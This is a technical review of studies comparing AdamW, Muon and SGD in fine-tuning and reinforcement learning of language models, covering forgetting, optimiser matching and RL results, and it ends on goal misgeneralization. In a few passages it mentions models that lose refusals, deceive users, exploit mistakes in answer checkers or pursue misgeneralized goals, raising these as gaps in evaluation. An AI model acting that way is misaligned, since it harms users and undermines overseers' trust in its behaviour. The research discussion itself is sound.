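With almost any optimiser, a model fine-tuned at a lower learning rate forgets less, because it changes less, but it also learns less. Researchers therefore fine-tune at many learning rates and plot each model's loss on the new task against its loss on pretraining text. For each optimiser, the runs that no other run beats on both measures form a frontier. If one optimiser's frontier is better throughout, models trained with it forget less at the same loss on the new task. Comparing frontiers is the fine-tuning equivalent of comparing pretrained models at matched loss.

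The way fine-tuning methods are compared can change the conclusion. LoRA, a popular way to save memory, freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small correction to each matrix, written as the product of two narrow matrices. Earlier work found that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, point out that this comparison used one learning rate per method. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less. When they searched over learning rates on the language model GPT-2, for every LoRA model they found a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much.

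### The case for keeping the pretraining optimiser

Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 once with AdamW and once with Muon, then fine-tuned both models on maths, code and general instructions. In each case, fine-tuning with the same optimiser used in pretraining gave the better trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting earlier abilities. Models fine-tuned with SGD could learn the new tasks reasonably well but forgot far more. The team also fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, an open model from Meta that was pretrained with AdamW, on maths problems, and AdamW again beat Muon and LoRA. They had no comparable model pretrained with Muon, so they could not test whether Muon would do better on such a model at this size.

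Qu and colleagues found the same pattern in two models with 561 million weights, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The table gives perplexity after fine-tuning divided by perplexity before, so lower is better.

| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | **0.716** | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | **0.710** |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
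| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

They attribute the penalty to the two optimisers' different implicit biases, since an update that suits the kind of solution one optimiser tends to find may disrupt the other kind. The best learning rate was lower when the optimisers differed, which supports this explanation because it suggests that the pretrained knowledge was more fragile. LoRA, which limits how far the weights can move, reduced the penalty by 39% for the Muon-pretrained model and 78% for the Adam-pretrained one.

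Llama 2-7B learned less and forgot more when fine-tuning switched to Muon than when it stayed with Adam. After full fine-tuning on maths, the model solved 57.4% of school maths problems in a test set with Muon and 61.7% with Adam. Its average score on common-sense tests fell from 63.5% to 55.4% with Muon and to 56.8% with Adam.

Liu and colleagues derive a more specific mechanism. At the end of pretraining, the slopes of the pretraining loss are close to zero, so the rise in loss depends mainly on the square of the weight change. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, they approximate the rise, up to a constant factor, as

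$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\|\Delta W\,x\|^2$$

where ΔW is the change to W during fine-tuning and the average is over the inputs that the layer receives on pretraining text. Fine-tuning therefore does little harm if it barely changes the layer's outputs on those inputs.

In their experiments, models pretrained with AdamW had sparser layer inputs than models pretrained with Muon, with more of the entries near zero. For example, the sparse input (1, 0, 0, 0) and the dense input (½, ½, ½, ½) both have length one. If sign descent, standing in for Adam, changes each of the four weights that produce one output by 0.1, the change has length 0.2 and alters the output by 0.1 on the sparse input and by up to 0.2 on the dense one. Other changes of length 0.2 can alter the output by 0.2 on either input. Adam's evenly spread changes therefore alter the output less than other changes of the same length can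 on the sparse inputs that pretraining with AdamW produces, but they have no such advantage on dense inputs.

A theorem generalises this argument. Under the paper's assumptions, an optimiser from the same family as the pretraining one comes within an unspecified constant factor of the least possible forgetting for a given improvement on the new task. The measured differences between Adam and Muon are small enough to fall within such a factor. Liu and colleagues concede that one of the assumptions, that pretraining makes the layer inputs as small as possible in the optimiser's own norm, may be slightly too strong.

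### Does Muon simply forget more?

Muon may cause more forgetting than AdamW whatever the model's history, which would explain the results on Llama 2-7B without any effect of matching. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports that Muon and its variants caused about 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in a small GPT-2 model, and about 2.1 times as much in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million weights. Most optimisers caused the most forgetting when the new data were code or maths, and the least when they were music.

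But models trained with Muon do not always forget more. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) trained a model on a sequence of tasks with a plain form of LoRA. With Muon, plain LoRA matched or outperformed two methods designed to prevent forgetting. Each Muon update spread over about 7 effective directions, compared with fewer than 2 for AdamW. The result fits Qu and colleagues' finding that LoRA removes much of Muon's disadvantage.

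To find out whether matching the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers matters in itself, researchers have to vary both and separate each one's effect from any effect that depends on the combination.

### A grid of 49 combinations

In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues tested whether switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning harms a model. They pretrained seven models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens each. Each training step used a Muon update with probability p and an AdamW update otherwise, and each model had a different value of p, from 0 (pure AdamW) to 1 (pure Muon). They then fine-tuned each model with each of the same seven mixtures on a broad collection of instructions and answers, running every combination with three random seeds. If switching optimisers is harmful, the harm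 should grow as the pretraining and fine-tuning mixtures become less alike.

They wrote the score for pretraining mixture i and fine-tuning mixture j as

$$X_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_{ij}$$

where μ is the average over the grid, α_i is the effect of the pretraining mixture, β_j is the effect of the fine-tuning mixture, and γ_ij is the interaction. A benefit from matching would appear as better values of γ where i and j are equal.

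The next table gives the results for the four pure combinations. Forgetting is the rise in loss on pretraining text. The last column comes from a second pair of models, pretrained on eight times as much data.

| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Average score on six benchmarks | Forgetting | Average score, 8 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, AdamW | 15.8 | 0.49 | 22.0 |
| AdamW, Muon | 17.2 | 0.73 | 21.9 |
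| Muon, AdamW | 17.0 | 0.36 | 24.7 |
| Muon, Muon | 18.8 | 0.38 | 27.6 |

In the full grid, the interactions between pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers had small effects on benchmark scores, with no consistent pattern. Using the same optimiser for both stages changed scores by −0.2 points for AdamW and +0.2 for Muon, about as much as scores varied between seeds. The choice of fine-tuning optimiser had a larger effect, and scores rose with the share of Muon updates regardless of which optimiser was used for pretraining.

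Matching the fine-tuning optimiser to the pretraining optimiser reduced forgetting, but only relative to what their separate effects would predict. For the four pure combinations, the interaction lowers forgetting by about 0.06 when the optimisers match. Most of this comes from the AdamW-pretrained model, which forgot much more when fine-tuned with Muon than with AdamW. The Muon-pretrained model forgot about the same amount with either.

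Zhao and colleagues also continued pretraining on the original kind of text, to check whether the change of data was hiding any harm from switching optimisers. When every combination used the same learning rate, models that kept their original optimiser did slightly better. This advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned the rate for each combination. Models pretrained mostly with Muon needed a higher rate after the switch to AdamW, so the shared rate had put the switched runs at a disadvantage. In any case, the choice of optimiser at this stage changed a given model's final loss by less than 0.002.

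The models pretrained on more data give less support to the paper's conclusion that matching doesn't matter. Fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW raised the Muon-pretrained model's score by 2.9 points and left the AdamW-pretrained model's score unchanged. By the same calculation, matching adds about 0.75 points, compared with 0.1 for the four pure combinations on less data. The variation between fine-tuning seeds is too small to explain the larger effect, but it could be peculiar to these two models, since there was only one pretrained model of each kind.

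Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned six open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all pretrained with AdamW. Muon gave a higher average score than AdamW on five of them, though the differences on Alibaba's Qwen models were mostly tiny. On Llama 2-7B, Muon averaged 41.2 to AdamW's 38.2, and it was ahead even on the set of school maths problems where Qu and colleagues had found it four points behind. The two experiments probably differ most in their data. Qu and colleagues used only maths problems for that test, while Zhao and colleagues used a broad mixture. Switching optimisers may do more harm when the new data are narrow, but no one has yet tested this by varying only the breadth of the data.

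### More pretraining data favours AdamW

Results from Liu and colleagues provide weak evidence that Muon's lead in pretraining may not last through fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, their Muon-pretrained GPT-2 had a loss of 3.20 on maths problems, compared with 3.51 for the AdamW version. After each model was fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain it, Muon's frontier on maths was slightly worse than AdamW's.

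Researchers suspected that models trained with Muon memorise examples before learning the patterns in them. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of ordinary text and shuffled text, which a model can learn only by memorising it. Given 128 tokens from a shuffled training sequence, models trained with Muon reproduced the next eight tokens exactly 12.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for AdamW and 1.3% for SGD. On ordinary training sequences the order was reversed, with 44.8% for Muon, 49.8% for AdamW and 60.3% for SGD. The result supports their suspicion, but the ordinary sequences were also training data, so it doesn't show how well each model would handle new text.

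Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, studied the pretraining optimiser's effect on a much larger scale, with nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models with 30 million to 600 million parameters. They fine-tuned AdamW-pretrained models with AdamW, and Muon-pretrained models with both optimisers, then compared the best frontier each pretrained model could reach.

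Muon gave the lower pretraining loss for every model size and amount of data. It also gave the better frontier after fine-tuning when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW did better with more. For four fine-tuning datasets, the table gives the smallest amount of pretraining data, in tokens per parameter, at which AdamW was ahead.

| Parameters | Instructions (Alpaca) | School maths (GSM8K) | Music (MusicPile) | Maths questions (StackMathQA) |
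|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The researchers doubled the budget from one test to the next, so they know each crossover only to within a factor of two, but the trend is still clear. A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. All the crossovers for the largest model are at or below this figure.

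Li and colleagues found two reasons for the trend. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, Muon's lead in pretraining loss shrinks as models grow. Muon-pretrained models also forget more than AdamW-pretrained ones at the same loss on the new task, and this gap widens.

The reversal also appeared when the researchers chose the pretraining learning rate for the best results after fine-tuning instead of the lowest pretraining loss. They also tried two standard remedies for forgetting on the 60-million-parameter models. One mixes some pretraining text into the new data. The other, elastic weight consolidation, uses the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for pretraining text. Both reduced forgetting, and on two datasets they could move the crossover from 80 to 320 tokens per parameter. AdamW still led at large budgets, except in one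 case at the largest budget.

### The margin-to-spread ratio

To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues looked at the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Training can leave the correct token far ahead of the average wrong one while some wrong ones remain close behind. They define the margin-to-spread ratio as

$$\rho=\frac{h}{\kappa}$$

where h is the correct token's score minus the average score of the wrong ones, and κ is the standard deviation of the wrong scores.

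Two models can have almost the same loss but very different ratios. Suppose there are three wrong answers, which score 3, 4 and 5 below the correct one in the first model and 2.7, 5 and 9 below it in the second. The loss is about 0.07 for both, but the ratio is 4.9 for the first model and 2.1 for the second.

The ratio matters if fine-tuning acts like random noise in the scores. When noise of standard deviation σ is added to each score, the expected share of wrong answers that stay below the correct one is at least

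$$\frac{\rho^2}{\rho^2+1+2\sigma^2/\kappa^2}$$

With noise as large as the spread, this guarantees 89% for the first model and 60% for the second. This comparison scales the noise to each model's own spread. If both models instead receive the same very large noise, the second has the better guarantee, because its wrong answers are farther away on average.

The theorem concerns a single matrix W that stores N facts. Each fact pairs a key vector u with a value vector v, both with d random entries. For the key uᵢ, each candidate value vⱼ gets the score vⱼᵀWuᵢ. The ratio γ = N/d, the number of facts per dimension, serves as the data budget. Training starts at W = 0 and takes one step. Gradient descent produces a multiple of the negative gradient G, while Muon sets all the singular values of G to one and produces a multiple of the result. The step size does not affect ρ, because it changes h and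 κ by the same factor.

It is therefore fair to compare the two matrices after scaling them to the same Euclidean size. The average margin is proportional to the sum of the products of W's entries with G's. For a given size, W = G makes this sum as large as possible, so gradient descent has the larger margin. When there are many facts per dimension, Muon's margin is 8/(3π) times as large, or about 85%. But gradient descent also has the larger spread, by a factor of about √(1 + 2/γ), because the vectors of the fact in question interfere with the scores of the wrong answers. Leaving out smaller corrections,

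$$\frac{\rho_{\text{GD}}}{\rho_{\text{Muon}}}\approx\frac{3\pi/8}{\sqrt{1+2/\gamma}}$$

This is less than 1 when γ is small, passes 1 at about γ = 5, and approaches 1.18 as γ grows. By the theorem, once γ is large enough, gradient descent has the higher ratio and its lead grows with γ. In simulations of 10,000 steps, Muon also led at small budgets and gradient descent at large ones.

Real language models behave similarly. Models pretrained with Muon have a higher margin-to-spread ratio than those pretrained with AdamW at small data budgets, but a lower one at large budgets. Across 72 pretrained models, those with higher ratios also tended to tolerate more random noise in their weights (rank correlation 0.83).

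Three of the paper's own results count against the ratio as a full explanation. First, the theorem concerns gradient descent, not AdamW. When Li and colleagues replaced gradient descent with sign descent, which is AdamW's first step, the ratio for sign descent was still only 93% of Muon's at the largest budget they tried. Second, the crossover moved to larger budgets as the matrix grew in the longer simulations, whereas in language models it moves to smaller ones. Third, when they added noise to the weights of language models, the loss of the Muon-pretrained model rose more at every budget, including the small budgets where Muon has the higher ratio. Muon's better results at small budgets must therefore come from its lower starting loss, not from greater robustness.

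### How far the two large studies agree

Zhao and colleagues mainly asked whether the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers should match, while Li and colleagues asked which pretraining optimiser gives a model the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. It can therefore be true both that matching adds little to benchmark scores and that the pretraining optimiser matters.

Where the studies overlap, they largely agree on the effect of matching the fine-tuning optimiser to the pretraining one. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their 60-million-parameter models on GSM8K with both AdamW and Muon. AdamW gave the better frontier at every budget for AdamW-pretrained models, but neither optimiser was consistently better for Muon-pretrained models. Zhao and colleagues' figures for forgetting show the same asymmetry. There is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning an AdamW-pretrained model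 with Muon increases forgetting. The evidence is weaker for fine-tuning a Muon-pretrained model with AdamW, although Liu and Qu and their colleagues did find a penalty.

The studies seem to conflict on the pretraining optimiser. The 1.2-billion-parameter models were pretrained on 20 or 160 tokens per parameter. If the trend in the crossover table continued to that size, AdamW should have been ahead at both budgets. Instead, the Muon-pretrained models scored higher on the benchmarks at both. They also forgot less at the smaller budget, the only one with figures for forgetting.

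Part of the explanation is probably that Zhao and colleagues measured forgetting at one learning rate, not at equal loss on the new task. Their figures imply that, in the pair of models with more pretraining data, the Muon-pretrained model's weight matrices were about 2.7 times as large as the other's. If that also holds for the models in the grid, the same learning rate changed the Muon-pretrained weights proportionally less, so those models would be expected to forget and learn less. The broad fine-tuning data and the use of benchmark scores could also have favoured Muon. Plotting full frontiers for the 1.2-billion-parameter models would show whether the crossover continues at that size.

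### What losses and benchmark scores miss

A model's loss on pretraining text can rise without the model losing abilities. In Zhao and colleagues' table, the AdamW-pretrained model forgot roughly 50% more by this measure when fine-tuned with Muon than with AdamW, but scored 1.4 points higher on the benchmarks. A model that has learned to write like an assistant will predict ordinary web pages less well, even if it retains all the facts in them.

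Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but only the ones they test, and small models may be too weak for them. On MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, the models with less pretraining data scored between 22% and 25%, which is no better than guessing. This part of the average could not have shown a benefit from matching even if there was one.

The average loss can also hide forgetting that is concentrated in rare tokens, because they make up little of any test text. According to *A Deafening Silence* (2026), much of the forgetting after the training data changes subject comes from tokens that rarely occur in the new data. Whenever such a token is not the correct answer, training pushes its score down. The slope is tiny because the model already gives the token a low probability. SGD would therefore change the score very little, but Adam's rescaling can turn a long run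 of tiny slopes into steps of normal size. Muon does not prevent this, because developers who use it normally train the output layer with AdamW.

The same problem applies to behaviour. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests, and the choice between refusing and complying depends on one token in every 10,000 of the test text. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusing from 99% to 1%, the loss on that token rises by 4.6, but the average loss rises by less than 0.0005, far less than the differences between random seeds in Zhao and colleagues' measurements of forgetting. None of these comparisons of Muon and AdamW tested refusals, honesty or emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. Two fine-tuned models could therefore match on every number in this section's tables even if one refuses dangerous requests and the other complies.

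## Reinforcement learning runs on language models

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer to a maths question, say, and earns a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close relative. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer i the advantage

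$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r lists the rewards of the group. If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The gradient then favours every token of the correct answer and disfavours the tokens of the others. A group of all correct or all wrong answers teaches the model nothing. Every correct answer earns the same reward, so many policies are equally good, as in the three-action example.

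### SGD against AdamW

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Adam?* that SGD does about as well as AdamW in this kind of reinforcement learning, despite its poor reputation for training large transformers. The table gives average test scores, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens, and the share of weights that training changed by more than 0.00001. The last row is a longer, 500-step run on puzzles that become harder as the model improves. Its scores come from the same tests as the maths rows.

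| Model and training task | Score, AdamW | Score, SGD | Weights changed, AdamW | Weights changed, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 69.5 | 70.0 | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 58.2 | 56.8 | 8.9% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, code | 42.7 | 51.0 | 8.0% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, puzzles | 57.1 | 56.5 | 13.3% | 0.16% |

SGD also roughly matched AdamW on Llama 3.1 8B and in runs that replaced GRPO with PPO, which estimates advantages with a critic. The evidence that SGD can outperform AdamW is weaker. The researchers tried five learning rates for SGD before settling on 0.1 for nearly all their runs, but they always used 10⁻⁶ for AdamW. Two of the maths tests also have only 30 questions each, so one question changes either score by more than three points.

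Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two things AdamW adds to SGD are less useful in reinforcement learning. One is dividing each weight's step by √v, the recent size of that weight's gradient. The standard deviation of √v across weights was 22 times as large in supervised fine-tuning as in reinforcement learning, which they take to mean that individual step sizes matter less in reinforcement learning. But the effect of the rescaling depends on the ratios between different weights' values of √v, and shrinking every gradient by the same factor would lower the standard deviation without changing those ratios. Their measurements suggest that the ratios stayed large, because AdamW's effective learning rate, η/√v, ranged from about 0.1 to 100 across weights.

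The other addition is momentum, a running average of past gradients. In supervised fine-tuning, this average pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the current gradient, with a cosine of 0.997. In reinforcement learning the cosine was −0.007, so past gradients were no guide to the current one. The researchers attribute this to the policy changing the data it learns from as it trains, though noise from sampling only a few answers per problem could have the same effect. Adding either rescaling or momentum to SGD did not consistently improve the scores.

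Rounding is a more mundane explanation for the difference in how many weights change. These models store weights in bfloat16, a format with so few digits that the representable numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, and a much smaller change is lost to rounding. Gradients in these runs are typically of the order of 2 × 10⁻⁷. At a learning rate of 0.1, SGD moves a weight with that gradient by 2 × 10⁻⁸ per step, or about 0.000005 after 270 steps in the same direction, which is too little to count as a change. AdamW enlarges small gradients and could move the same weight by up to 0.00027. Results for the other optimisers fit this explanation. SGD with momentum changed as few weights as plain SGD, while RMSProp, which rescales gradients as AdamW does but has no momentum, changed even more than AdamW.

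Rounding can also make learning look sparse without affecting what the model learns. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) followed up an earlier claim that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network. When they repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

A later paper seems to contradict the result on SGD. Chen, Zhao and Wen (2026), in *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained three Qwen3 base models with GRPO. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 39.8% on maths tests when trained with AdamW, 7.2% with SGD and 8.9% with Muon. However, the highest learning rate in their search was 0.00002, and they don't list SGD among the optimisers they tuned. Mukherjee and colleagues used a rate of 0.1, which is 5,000 times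 as high, and found that SGD learned less at 0.01. The SGD model in the later paper therefore probably barely changed during training. This doesn't explain Muon's low score, because the search did include Muon.

### AdamW and Muon on maths problems

In the supervised experiments in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Muon usually gave higher benchmark scores than AdamW. Zhao and colleagues then trained models with GRPO on 35,000 maths problems, starting from two of their own 1.2-billion-parameter models, one previously trained with AdamW and one with Muon, and two Qwen3 models. For each combination, they tuned the learning rate on problems separate from the final tests and then ran three random seeds.

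The two optimisers produced nearly the same scores. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 51.2% to 77.8% with AdamW and 78.2% with Muon. The AdamW-pretrained model rose from 4.2% to 7.6% with AdamW and 8.0% with Muon, and the Muon-pretrained model rose from 8.4% to 11.3% with either. For Qwen3-4B, the difference between the optimisers was also within the variation between seeds.

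The weight changes that produced these scores were very different. The next table gives the average Euclidean size of the change to a weight matrix and the stable rank of that change. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.1, and one with two equal singular values has a stable rank of 2. The last two columns give the change, in percentage points, in the average score on six tests unrelated to the maths training.

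| Starting model | Size, AdamW | Size, Muon | Stable rank, AdamW | Stable rank, Muon | Other tests, AdamW | Other tests, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B, AdamW-pretrained | 0.070 | 0.116 | 13 | 359 | +0.04 | +0.35 |
| 1.2B, Muon-pretrained | 0.151 | 0.511 | 5 | 450 | −0.34 | −0.99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.058 | 0.213 | 17 | 515 | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.074 | 0.218 | 19 | 656 | +0.37 | +0.35 |

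Muon's changes were 1.7 to 3.7 times as large and spread over many more directions, yet neither optimiser consistently caused more forgetting. The increase in loss on pretraining text, which the researchers could measure only for their own models, also differed little between the optimisers. It was 0.008 with AdamW and 0.012 with Muon for the AdamW-pretrained model, and 0.038 and 0.040 for the other model.

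Muon's changes were larger partly because it worked best at learning rates two to four times as high as AdamW's. At equal rates, AdamW moved the model's answers further from those of the starting policy, possibly because it concentrates its change in a few directions. Even at the tuned rates, the spectral norm of AdamW's change, which limits the effect on a layer's output, was 1.6 to 3.3 times Muon's.

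### Why changes in the outputs predict forgetting better

Suppose a network outputs (w₁ + w₂)x. Raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 1 moves the weights a distance of 1.41 without changing any output. Raising both by 0.1 moves them only 0.14 but changes the output for every non-zero x. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless we also know which directions of change affect the outputs. A divergence between the output distributions before and after the change measures the effect directly.

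Shenfeld and colleagues compared several predictors of forgetting on a small network that had learned to tell odd digits from even ones and to classify pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For an image of an even digit, any even number counted as correct, so many output distributions could reach full accuracy. The best predictor of forgetting was the average KL divergence of the new policy from the starting one on the digit images. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for the spectral norm of the weight change and 34% for the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

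They also weighted the parameter change by the Fisher information matrix, a measure that should approximate a KL divergence when the change is small. This explained only 58%, perhaps because the changes were too large for the approximation, or because they computed the matrix on inputs from the old task.

Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain why divergence on the new task should predict forgetting on an old one. They did test the link by training the network on the fully correct labels closest to its original outputs, and it forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. The relationship was looser in language models, where the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting.

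The GRPO runs of Zhao and colleagues give modest support. For all four starting models, the optimiser that led to less divergence from the starting policy also led to better results on the six other tests. However, this pattern would occur by chance one time in 16. For the Qwen3 models, divergence also did not reliably predict the rise in loss on general text or conversations.

Divergence could also explain why the optimisers differed so little in forgetting. A model that learns from its own answers mostly shifts probability among answers it already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this keeps it closer to its starting policy than training on answers written by someone else. They offer a theorem that policy gradient methods reach the optimal policy nearest the start, and they support this by treating each update as refitting the policy to its own correct answers. In the three-action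 example, such refitting leads to the natural gradient's solution, while the plain gradient on scores reaches a different one. Learning from its own answers therefore doesn't guarantee that a model reaches the same policy under every optimiser.

### Muon in household and shopping tasks

In agentic tasks, the model chooses a series of actions instead of writing one long answer, as it would for a maths problem, and feedback on whether the actions worked usually comes only at the end. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores that allows up to 50 actions per task. They used GRPO and two variants that give more credit to the individual actions that helped. One of these, GiGPO, compares actions that the model took from the same state in different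 attempts.

For the smallest model, the researchers first tested how the learning rate affects AdamW's performance. The table gives the average success rate over the last evaluations of each run.

| AdamW learning rate | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 10.5% | 34.5% |
| 0.000003 | 8.7% | 28.2% |
| 0.000005 | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| 0.00001 | 0% | 0% |

At the second learning rate, individual runs with GiGPO ended with success rates anywhere between 3% and 63%. Muon remained stable at a nominal learning rate of 0.00003. Compared with AdamW at its lowest rate, Muon raised success late in training by 11 percentage points with GRPO, 24 with GiGPO and 11 with GraphGPO, averaged over five seeds each. Taken alone, the gain with GRPO could be due to chance, but the pooled result is statistically significant.

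With larger models, much of Muon's advantage was in speed. On the 3-billion-parameter model with GraphGPO, every configuration ended with a success rate between 93% and 95%. Muon first reached 75% after 30 updates, while AdamW needed 65 at its usual learning rate and 40 at three times that rate. The largest gap was in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the smallest model completed 69% of tasks with Muon and less than 1% with AdamW. That comparison used only AdamW's lowest learning rate, so poor tuning may account for part of the gap.

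Muon's steps differed from AdamW's in size as well as direction. They were 3.5 times as large, measured by the root mean square change to a weight. To separate the two effects, Ruan, Lin and colleagues also ran Muon with a different scaling rule, which reduced its steps to 0.8 times the size of AdamW's. Late success was 66% with standard Muon, 38% with AdamW and 26% with the smaller Muon steps, so Muon's direction alone was not enough to produce the gains.

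Larger steps alone were not enough either. Tripling AdamW's learning rate, which should bring its steps close to the size of Muon's, lowered its average success. The results fit the explanation that large steps produce the gain and Muon's direction makes them safe. The control does not establish this, because the new scaling rule also changed how the movement was divided among layers. All the runs also used the same penalty setting for moving away from the starting policy, and another setting might have let AdamW take larger steps.

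The paper's appendix suggests when Muon's direction should help. Suppose the true gradient has strength s in some direction and the sampled rewards add noise with standard deviation σ. Idealised Muon takes a step of fixed size in that direction, with the sign of the noisy estimate. The sign is correct with probability Φ(s/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the expected progress is

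$$s\,\big(2\,\Phi(s/\sigma)-1\big)$$

If the noise is half as strong as the signal, the step achieves 95% of what it would with a noiseless estimate. If the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, the step is just as large but achieves 8%. Muon should therefore help when the weak directions of the gradient carry reliable information, and waste much of its movement when they are mostly noise.

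Chen, Zhao and Wen found that the gradient becomes concentrated in fewer directions during GRPO. This did not happen in supervised fine-tuning, and happened much less with random rewards. Their optimiser discards the weak directions, the opposite of Muon's approach, and scored 2.3 to 5 points higher than AdamW on maths. These results fit Muon's failure in their experiments, but not its success in those of Zhao and colleagues, who trained on similar problems. Using the noise theory to explain the disagreement would require measuring s and σ in both settings.

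Developers have already adopted Muon for reinforcement learning, although the question remains open. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Zyphra used Muon for most of a reasoning model's weight matrices in every stage of reinforcement learning. The team set momentum to zero because successive batches come from different policies, which is much the same argument that Mukherjee and colleagues make. They note that the report includes no controlled comparison with AdamW, SGD or Muon with momentum, so the model's strong maths and coding scores show only that this choice can work.

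### Equal scores and different policies

Large differences in weights came with similar test scores in both the SGD and the Muon experiments, so the number of weights changed and the rank of the change are not reliable evidence that behaviour changed. Equal scores are not reliable evidence of equal behaviour either. Two models could each average 50% on a test of 100 problems, one by solving the same 50 every time and the other by solving each problem on half its attempts. With ten attempts per problem, the first would still solve 50 and the second nearly all 100.

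In the coding experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B's success rate per attempt was 8.3 percentage points higher after training with SGD than with AdamW, but the gap was only 1.8 points when the model had ten attempts at each problem. SGD had mostly made the model more reliable on problems that the AdamW version could also solve sometimes. The apparent size of the optimiser's effect therefore depends on which measure is reported.

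These studies mostly measure whether models answer maths questions correctly, write programs that pass tests, and complete chores and purchases. Zhao and colleagues also used six tests covering common sense, general knowledge, coding, following instructions and avoiding popular misconceptions, but combined the scores into one average, in which a gain on one test can hide a loss on another. None of the comparisons between optimisers tested for goal misgeneralization, or for whether the models refused dangerous requests, deceived users or exploited mistakes in the program that checks their answers.

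The divergence measurements don't show whether the policies differ from each other, because they compare each trained model with its starting point. Two policies can be equally far from the start and still far from each other. Zhao and colleagues trained three seeds with each optimiser, enough for a first test of this. They could give all the models the same prompts and check whether an AdamW model and a Muon model disagree more than two AdamW models do, as Cortesi and colleagues did for share prices.

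## Tests of values and goals

Two agents can earn the same reward in training while pursuing different goals, if both goals lead to the same actions there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

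Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains competent in a new environment but earns little reward because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. One test separates this from plain incompetence by comparing how probable the agent's path would be for a program pursuing some goal and for one that reacts to its surroundings by fixed rules. In a simple grid, a path straight to the wrong place was far more probable for the goal-pursuing program, while aimless wandering was more than ten times as probable for the rule-following one.

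*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition of the term beyond reinforcement learning. In this version, the system must be able to do the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour there fits a different goal. The system doesn't need to represent a goal internally.

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. They conclude that, because most real problems meet both conditions, the outcome depends mainly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of the weights that do equally well in training, and say that which one training reaches depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random starting weights. The optimiser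 is part of the training algorithm, so it could affect the outcome, but neither paper singles it out.

### Learning a traveller's preferences

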